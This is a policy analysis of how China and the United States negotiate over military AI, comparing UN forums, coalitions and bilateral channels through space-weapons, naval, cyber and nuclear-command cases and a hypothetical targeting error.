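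China and Russia submitted a draft treaty on space weapons to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008 and revised it in 2014. It would ban placing weapons in outer space and using or threatening force against objects there. The Conference has never begun to negotiate it. The United States objected that the draft had no way to verify compliance and would not stop states from building or testing ground-launched missiles that can destroy satellites. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in 2007.

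In April 2022 the United States made a different proposal. It promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which scatter dangerous debris in orbit, and asked other countries to do the same. Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) lists nine more countries that had joined by December, all of them American allies or partners except perhaps Switzerland.

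China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, objected that the pledge did not cover developing, deploying or using weapons, or interfering with satellites. He said China welcomed measures that truly prevented an arms race but opposed attempts to expand "a unilateral military advantage in the name of arms control", according to the South China Morning Post's *China warns US against attempts to dominate outer space*.

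The United States then took the idea to the General Assembly. On 7 December 2022 the Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states not to conduct such tests (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). SpaceRef reports that China voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Belarus, Iran and five others, while India and Pakistan abstained.

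This vote is unusually informative because an American proposal that began outside the UN came to the UN with its central demand unchanged. If the forum had been China's main objection, the move should have softened its opposition. China could at least have abstained, as it did on autonomous weapons, but it voted no, and its stated reasons concerned what the pledge left out.

Each proposal favored its sponsor. The Chinese and Russian treaty would have restricted weapons in orbit, which China feared the United States would deploy, but not missiles on the ground. The American pledge restricted only tests of those missiles. The United States had already shown that its missiles could destroy a satellite, so it gave up little by promising not to repeat the test. China had shown the same and could also have joined the pledge without losing a proven weapon.

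Li's complaint looked better founded after 14 September 2026, when the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, acknowledged for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). China urged Washington to stop its military build-up in space and repeated its opposition to weapons there (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop expanding military build-up in outer space*, 2026). But on 5 December Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that China had used a weapon from space for the first time and had tried to conceal it. Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) describes it as a test for missile defense. If Paparo is right, China was testing the kind of weapon that its draft treaty would keep out of orbit.

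China and the United States have held few direct talks on space. They began a dialogue on civil space in 2015 and held an exchange on space security in May 2016, but both seem to have lapsed after 2017. Since 2011, US law has also barred NASA from working with China bilaterally without special approval. When the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention space, although the US government had acknowledged its orbital weapons two months earlier.

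One episode does fit channelling. In December 2021, China complained to the UN secretary-general that its space station had twice moved to avoid satellites of the American company SpaceX. The United States replied that it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact it directly, and China said that its emails had gone unanswered. Whoever was right, the safety problem ended up in a UN document partly because the two countries had no direct channel that both trusted. On this reading, China used the UN as a substitute for direct contact and had not refused that contact to protect the UN.

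The space case gives some support to separate tracks and little to exclusion. China and the United States failed to agree both at the UN and outside it because they wanted to restrict different weapons.

### How far these cases resemble military AI

The three older cases differ from military AI most in what each side can observe. When two aircraft nearly collide, both crews see it, and radar and cameras record the distance. A company can find intruders in its network, though proving which government sent them is harder. A destroyed satellite leaves debris that many countries can track. An observer sees only the dive of a loitering munition, and the owner can change its software overnight without altering its appearance.

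Newer space weapons are a closer parallel to military AI. The Arms Control Association notes that China, Russia and the United States probably all have spacecraft that can approach another satellite and interfere with it. A craft that can approach a satellite to inspect it may also be able to damage it, so its purpose is hard to judge from its design. This is also the area where China and the United States have agreed on the least.

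The naval agreements suggest that the two sides could avoid part of the problem by regulating conduct that the other can see. For example, both navies could program their drones to stay 500 meters from crewed ships, and to climb and turn away if they lost contact with their operators. A ship's crew could check both rules with radar, without knowing anything about the software. The existing air annex would need some changes, because it relies on a "prudent pilot" who can explain a maneuver over the radio, and a drone that has lost its link may have no one to do this. Such rules would not show whether a human had approved an attack, and they would not cover decision-support software, which is used inside a headquarters, out of the other side's sight.

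The incentives also differ. The naval talks followed a death and several near misses, and the cyber agreement followed a threat of sanctions. AI failure has not yet caused any publicly known accident between the Chinese and American militaries. It is encouraging that the two governments agreed on an AI channel anyway, but they may not put much effort into the details until something goes wrong.

Finally, security companies outside both governments could count intrusions and publish the results, so neither government depended entirely on the other's word about the cyber agreement. The dialogue on commercial AI models might have a similar check, since researchers outside the companies can test many of those models. Military systems have no such outside check, so a promise about human control over them would be much harder to verify than Xi's promise on trade secrets, which American officials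 were already calling broken three years after he made it.

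## What the cases show about Beijing's motives and about safety exchange

China's reasons for preferring the UN affect what an American negotiator can usefully propose. If Beijing mainly wants a veto, bilateral talks should not worry it, because it can block any agreement there too. If it mainly wants to keep its armed forces free of limits, a proposal that is too intrusive for bilateral talks will be just as unwelcome at the UN.

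### The cases side by side

The last column gives the highest level of exchange between China and the United States, on a scale from shared principles (1) to technical methods or data (4).

| Case | Decision rule | Main sponsor | What China did | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons, 2016–2026 | Consensus | CCW states jointly | Proposed a narrow ban; accepted the 2026 report and mandate | 1, with general wording on 3 |
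| General Assembly on LAWS, 2023–2026 | Majority | Austria | Abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026 | None |
| General Assembly on military AI, 2025 | Majority | Netherlands and South Korea | Voted for; attended the 2026 exchanges | None |
| General Assembly on nuclear command, 2025 | Majority | Mexico | Abstained | None |
| General Assembly on civilian AI, 2024 | Adopted without a vote | United States and China, one text each | Co-sponsored both | 1, civilian only |
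| General Assembly on anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Majority | United States | Voted against | None |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsement | United States | Stayed out | None |
| Summit texts on military AI, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Endorsement | Host governments | Endorsed the first, declined the others | 1, in 2023 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Separate treaty | China | Founded it | None |
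| Rules for ships and aircraft, 2014–2015 | Both agree | Both militaries | Agreed | 2, partly 3 |
| Promise on cyber theft, 2015 | Both agree | United States | Agreed | 2 |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Both agree | United States | Agreed | 1 |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Both agree | Both governments | Agreed | 2, not known to be working |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Both agree | Known from the American account | Has not confirmed it | 1 at most |

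China has supported some texts that could pass by majority vote and withheld support from others. It has done the same with texts that governments simply endorse, so the decision rule alone explains little about its choices. Apart from some general wording in Geneva, everything above level 1 came from talks between the Chinese and US governments. Only the rules for ships and aircraft led officers to compare procedures.

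Counting rows would be misleading, though, because a summit text requires much less of a government than a treaty does, and one quarrel with Washington can affect several cases at once.

### Three versions of a nuclear promise

The texts on nuclear weapons allow a closer comparison because China considered similar promises in a coalition, in a bilateral meeting and at the UN in little more than a year.

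GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that 60 of the 100 countries at the Seoul summit in September 2024 promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", and that China did not. The White House had already disclosed that China refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. Two months after the summit, in Lima, China accepted a sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 it abstained on the General Assembly's version, which also covered command and communications systems.

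China accepted the narrowest wording, at Lima, and declined the two broader ones, including the UN version. If the forum mattered most to Beijing, the UN version should have been the easiest to support. The comparison is imperfect because Lima was also the only one of the three occasions when Xi was meeting an American president, and both leaders probably wanted something to announce. Still, these cases are the closest thing to a test of whether the forum matters, because the principle stays roughly the same while the forum changes.

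### Five explanations and what they predict

Scholars and officials have offered at least five explanations for China's preference for UN forums. They overlap, and a government can have several motives, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | UN votes | Coalitions | Bilateral talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection by the consensus rule | Resist decisions by majority | Stay out of groups where it has no veto | No objection, since it has a veto |
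| Support from developing countries | Vote with the developing-country majority | Found or join groups they find useful | Avoid deals that seem to exclude them |
| Resistance to US alliances | Judge texts by their sponsors | Refuse American-led groups | Acceptable, especially without US allies |
| Belief in universal rules | Support texts with very wide backing | Refuse groups that write rules for others | Practical arrangements only |
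| Avoidance of limits on the armed forces | Support discussion, withhold support from commitments | Refuse texts that could become stricter | Accept principles and hotlines, resist disclosure |

Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* argues that many states see the consensus rule as vital to their security because it lets them block any outcome that harms them. According to the article, this is why many major military powers want to keep LAWS in the CCW. China's abstentions on the LAWS resolutions and its ease with bilateral talks both fit this explanation well.

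But the consensus explanation does not account for China's votes on military AI in general. At the informal exchanges in June 2026, China supported a new UN process on the subject, although governments had not settled whether it would decide by majority or by consensus. Russia also attended, and said that any dialogue must be based on consensus and involve all the big powers. China's ambassador asked for a consensus-based framework too, so China cares about the decision rule, but it was more willing than Russia to support a process before that rule was certain.

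China has also had little need to use its own veto. American and Russian opposition was enough to make diplomats doubt that the Geneva experts would agree in September 2026 (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) put more weight on developing countries. They coded 794 texts of speeches by Chinese diplomats at the UN in 2024 and 2025 and counted how often AI appeared with other themes. Of 412 such links, 40 percent were with development and 13 percent with security. They conclude that Beijing presents itself as the leader of the Global South and keeps its principles vague, which limits outside scrutiny and leaves room for its own policies. They also note a commercial interest, since countries that receive Chinese training and infrastructure may later buy Chinese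 technology.

This explains the Shanghai organization and the 2024 civilian resolution very well, but it explains the weapons votes poorly. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries supported that year's LAWS resolution (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). That total must include most of the developing world, yet China abstained. It also abstained on Mexico's nuclear text. Both texts were recommendations, so a yes vote would have pleased many of Beijing's partners with little legal consequence.

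Chinese diplomats often complain about alliances. In one speech that Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote, China objected to a few countries imposing their rules on others and to "small circles" formed against particular nations. The same study suggests that this is a minor theme in what Chinese diplomats say about AI. Only 7 of the 412 links were with hegemony or the West, or 8 if references to the United States are included. These counts cover only public statements, which do not always reflect what worries the diplomats.

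Resistance to alliances could explain China's absence from the Political Declaration, but it explains less well why China co-sponsored an American resolution in 2024 and accepted an American request in Lima. Beijing seems willing to accept American ideas but reluctant to join a group that Washington leads. Even that reluctance does not easily explain China's refusal at A Coruña, because the United States declined the text too.

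Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the strongest statement of the universalist view in September 2024. He said that there was "only one system and one set of rules in the world", with the UN at its core, and that all countries should take part in a UN mechanism for governing AI. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło read such speeches to mean that the UN is the only legitimate place to make rules.

If universality were the main concern, however, New York would be the natural forum for autonomous weapons, because the General Assembly includes every UN member and the CCW does not. Bruun and colleagues report that 96 states took part in the 2025 consultations in New York, and that some UN members have no mission in Geneva. Gerald Mako writes for the Lieber Institute that China promotes the Geneva group because it includes the major powers, but the Assembly includes them too. The CCW does have experts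 and years of experience with the subject. Its other major difference from the Assembly is that a single state can block a decision.

The belief may still be sincere for civilian AI, where China has worked hard on UN resolutions. It also matches the foreign ministry's answer of September 2026, in which the ministry left global governance to the UN and communication to the dialogue with Washington. But it can't explain why China prefers the less universal of two UN-linked forums for weapons.

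Mako's own explanation is that Beijing wants to avoid constraining the People's Liberation Army. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* also calls China's position "strategically ambiguous" and says it has not stopped the army from trying to automate nearly everything it does. In March 2026, Mako expected China to make modest concessions on terminology that would not change the status quo. By November, China had accepted a much broader description of LAWS than its own but no binding limit, so the forecast has been fairly accurate so far.

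One report from November suggests otherwise. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarizing the Guardian, lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This is the best available indication of what China said that week, but it is somewhat imprecise, because the list also includes "European and NATO states", while the same summary says that Britain, France and Germany resisted being bound by a new law. Since Russia refused even the word "negotiate", states could express willingness with little risk of having to negotiate a protocol.

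The Political Declaration is another awkward case for this explanation, because its ten measures would have asked little of the Chinese military.

The explanation is also hard to test because it can fit almost anything China does. Critics can say that a vague text China supports imposes no limits, and that China rejects a precise text to avoid a limit. It would count against the explanation if China backed a binding rule against a weapon its forces wanted when the other powers were ready to accept that rule, but no such case has arisen.

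Even so, China's wish to avoid limits on its armed forces explains more of its choices about weapons than any of the other four motives. It accounts for China's positions on the nuclear texts, its abstentions on LAWS and its willingness to discuss military AI in general. The same motive would explain much American behavior too, so it does little to distinguish China. It also doesn't explain how Beijing chooses among options that would not limit its forces. In those choices, the wish for support from developing countries and the dislike of American-led groups seem to matter more, and they help explain why China signs some texts that impose no such limits but not others.

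### A targeting error and what its owner could disclose

Safety exchange depends on the forum as well as on motives, because a forum limits what even a willing government can say. A hypothetical fault illustrates this.

Suppose an American system searches infrared images for truck-mounted missile launchers. In daylight tests, it mistakes one civilian tanker truck in 200 for a launcher. In the hour after sunset, a full tank stays warmer than the road and looks like a missile canister, so the error rate rises to one truck in 12.

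A Chinese coastal district has three missile launchers and 600 tanker trucks on its roads. The system finds all three launchers at any hour. By day it also flags three tankers, so half of its six alerts are right. After sunset it flags 50 tankers, so only three of its 53 alerts are right. A tired analyst in a crisis might conclude that China was moving dozens of missiles out of their bases to prepare an attack.

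Something similar nearly happened in 2026, with a written report instead of images. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN story from 18 September. During the conflict between the United States and Iran that spring, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to the chatbot's report, the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

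The commentary suggests that this near miss led to the incident channel, since trade talks that covered AI began in New York two days after the story appeared. That timing is weak evidence, because the two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI safety, and neither has linked the ship to the channel. Also, an American analyst, not a call to Beijing, stopped the operation.

The table sets out roughly how much the owner of the tanker fault could tell others in each setting.

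| Information | CCW meeting | UN informal exchanges | Incident channel | Closed bilateral session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems can confuse civilian trucks with launchers | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with civilian examples | Yes, if it is happening now | Yes |
| The error rises after sunset | As one condition among many | On commercial images | Only if the warning needs it | Possibly |
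| One truck in 12 | No | No | No | Perhaps as a broad range |
| Images, sensor settings or software | No | No | No | Almost certainly not |

#### At a CCW meeting

A delegate in Geneva could say that changes in light or temperature sometimes cause errors in image recognition, and propose that armies test weapons in the conditions where they will use them. Other states could adopt that proposal as guidance. But the delegate could not easily go further, because a system in which a person approves each target is decision support, which falls outside the expert group's mandate.

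The other obstacle is the audience. All states and non-governmental groups can attend the expert group's meetings, according to Just Security, so an admission would reach rivals, campaigners and probably journalists. They would reasonably ask whether the software had already contributed to strikes on civilian trucks. Delegates can meet in private, as they did for the final drafting in November 2026, but any of the convention's 128 parties could still attend, so even a closed session is unsuitable for sharing military secrets.

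#### At the UN informal exchanges

The exchanges of June 2026 covered military AI in general, so the tanker fault would have been on topic even if a human approved each target. Researchers and companies also took part, so a university team could have shown the same weakness with commercial satellite images. That would have warned every government without revealing anything about an American system.

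The United States did not attend, however, and Just Security calls it the most notable absentee. China took the opportunity to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. If an American officer had been there and described a real fault, the Chinese delegation would have had a better example of weak oversight to cite. Chinese officers would face the same risk if they described their own faults, which is one reason states at open meetings agree on principles more readily than they admit problems.

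#### Over the incident channel

A warning can be useful with very little detail. The American caller could say that surveillance software had misread civilian traffic in a named district since 18:40, that the United States had discounted the reports, and that any unusual American flights in the next hour were meant to check them. The caller would not need to mention tankers, infrared or the error rate.

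Even this warning reveals that the United States was watching the district. The Chinese officer might also suspect that the call was meant to explain away preparations for a strike. A warning is easier to believe if the two sides have exchanged routine ones before, and if the caller promises something that radar can confirm, such as keeping aircraft outside a certain distance.

It is unclear whether the planned channel could be used for such a call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents "involving its models", as EconoTimes put it, which suggests commercial AI models more than targeting software. According to the Huxiu commentary, the governments also had not agreed who decides whether a threat to national security is serious, or whether one side may set the threshold alone. If only Beijing considers the tanker error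 serious, Washington has no duty to call.

#### In a closed bilateral session

Participants can share the most in a small closed meeting, but laws in both countries limit what they can say. A 1999 US statute bars the Pentagon from exchanges with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by exposing certain subjects, including surveillance and reconnaissance operations. US arms export rules treat technical data about weapons much like the weapons themselves, so a contractor's engineer would need a license to explain a weapon's fault to a Chinese officer, and US policy is to refuse such licenses for China. Chinese law protects the activities of the armed forces as state secrets. None of these laws prevents officials from discussing information that is already public.

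The United States also has a military reason to keep quiet about the error. If China knew about it, it could send warm tankers onto the roads at dusk and overwhelm American analysts with false alarms. If American engineers responded by making the software stricter, China could disguise its launchers as tankers. Mark Tsagas describes the general problem in Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*: governments want responsible restrictions on military AI but fear that a less scrupulous enemy will exploit them.

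The two militaries could avoid much of this by sharing a test and keeping their results private. They might choose a few thousand published images of civilian trucks, add shadows, snow and heat by computer, and agree on how to count mistakes. Each side would then run the test on its own systems. An American team that found the tanker problem could fix it without telling anyone. This would be exchange at the third level, and neither side would have to give the other any fourth-level data. Sharing the test would not prove that either side had run it, but each would have its own reason to do so, because it would not want its systems to mistake trucks for missiles.

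### Taking a bilateral text to the UN

Beijing and Washington could link the tracks by agreeing on something first and then bringing it to the UN. This would suit Zhou Bo, the retired Chinese colonel who wants the two powers to lead the rule-making. According to Yang, Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute said at the July 2026 lecture where Zhou spoke that a global convention was unrealistic for now. But Geiss thought countries broadly agreed that humanitarian law applies, humans must control the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command. These would be the obvious subjects for a short joint text.

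A small step in this direction may already have happened. According to the Guardian, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, the United States said during the November conference on autonomous weapons in Geneva that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over such weapons when they met in Shenzhen that week. The United States nevertheless remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

The best argument against this route is that it would let two governments with much to lose from strict rules write the first draft for everyone else. They could agree on weak rules and then refuse to negotiate changes with other states. China would also struggle to reconcile this route with its speeches against rules made by a few countries.

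A joint text from China and the United States would not stop other states from asking for more. The parties to the CCW could amend or reject it, and the General Assembly could pass something stronger. A joint text would also reduce the number of likely vetoes. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering in November while the Americans were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. If China and the United States had arrived with agreed wording on human control, Russia could still have blocked it but would have been more isolated.

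The Shenzhen understanding is not ready for this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Diplomats would first have to settle its wording, and Beijing would have to confirm it.

### Comparing reviews beside the Geneva sessions

The two militaries could also hold small meetings on testing and legal review during the weeks when the expert group meets in Geneva. No government appears to have published a plan for this, but the conditions are fairly good. Delegations will already be in Geneva for the group's two sessions in 2027, and China's 2022 working paper supported exchanges of practice on reducing risk. In June 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute opened a center in Geneva for AI, peace and security, which could be a useful platform for exchanges,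 according to Just Security.

The tanker fault suggests a good topic for a first meeting, which is how each side reviews software after engineers correct an error. Two lawyers and two test engineers from each side could usefully spend a morning discussing whether the new version needs a new legal review or only new tests, who decides, and how large a change must be before lawyers look at the system again. Their answers would describe procedures, so nobody would need to say how well a particular system works.

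Skeptics can point out that weapons reviews are among the subjects armed forces are least willing to discuss. Mako's complaint about Chinese secrecy also applies to other major powers, so the Chinese and American teams might only read published principles to each other. Smaller states might also resent the two powers meeting privately during a session meant for all states to work on common rules.

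An invented case makes the first problem less likely, because the teams can't use a general principle to settle who signs the form after a software update. If they still have nothing to say, they will have lost only a morning. The resentment is harder to avoid, but the two sides could try to reduce it by announcing the meeting beforehand and giving the expert group a short summary. They should also be free to discuss decision support.

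### A standing dialogue with a military branch

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a more permanent dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for reporting incidents and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would supervise several subgroups, which would include technical officials and industry representatives. For military AI in the physical world, they would adapt existing defense channels, including the maritime safety talks and the telephone link between the defense ministries.

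Under this arrangement, a defense channel could carry the warning about the tanker fault, and a technical subgroup could later discuss how to describe that kind of failure. Agreed definitions could then go to the UN without any of the incident records. That would be worth doing soon, because other groups are working on similar questions, and if each defines an AI incident differently, somebody will eventually have to reconcile the definitions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that discussions under French leadership in 2026 also covered incident sharing, with India, Brazil and South Korea among the partner countries.

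The weak point of this dialogue is that it is modeled on the maritime talks, which China suspended in 2022. China could do the same to the dialogue during the kind of crisis it is meant to handle. Godek and Elmgren argue that such mechanisms last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The maritime talks did resume, which partly supports their argument, but a regular schedule had not prevented the suspension. Keeping the incident line formally separate would help, because either side could then cancel a meeting and still take calls.

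Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises a different objection, that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and approve the next steps. This is a serious criticism of the September 2026 agreement, which named no agency. It is less damaging to Godek and Elmgren's plan, which assigns lead agencies to the subgroups, though those agencies may still lack engineers.

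### A new UN working group, or no link at all

At the June exchanges, most states wanted a new UN process on military AI, and many favored a working group open to every member. Several suggested that it focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. China and the United States could report there on any agreements they reach with each other, which would suit Beijing's view of the UN's role.

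According to Just Security, Washington would almost certainly not take part under the current administration. Without the United States, the group could not support any exchange between the U.S. and Chinese militaries, and might become another place to criticize Washington. Just Security suggests requiring consensus for any outcome, which might bring in the Americans and Russians because they could block whatever they disliked. But the new forum would then share the CCW's main weakness. That may be acceptable for voluntary measures such as a common format for incident warnings, because states that disagree can choose not to use it.

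MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose much simpler bilateral talks. Technical experts and senior officials would exchange good practices on cybersecurity, misuse of AI to make weapons, and reliability failures, without negotiating anything. The talks would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Since they would produce no rules to bring to the UN, nobody would need to argue about that forum.

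The drawback is that the tanker fault might never come up. Although it is a reliability failure, a civilian delegation would have no authority to discuss a military system. Good practices for chatbots also don't cover how to distinguish a launcher from a truck at dusk. MacCarthy and Schonander could answer that a modest exchange is more likely to survive, and that experts who have compared civilian tests will find military ones easier to discuss later. That seems right, provided that the defense channels take up the military cases in the meantime.

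China would probably have to propose any link to the UN, since Washington has shown no interest in one. Tsinghua University's security studies center, CISS, observed in 2026 that one government, apparently China's, had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue and was leaving many of the proposals to the United States. Asking to send agreed definitions to the UN would be an easy way for China to change that.
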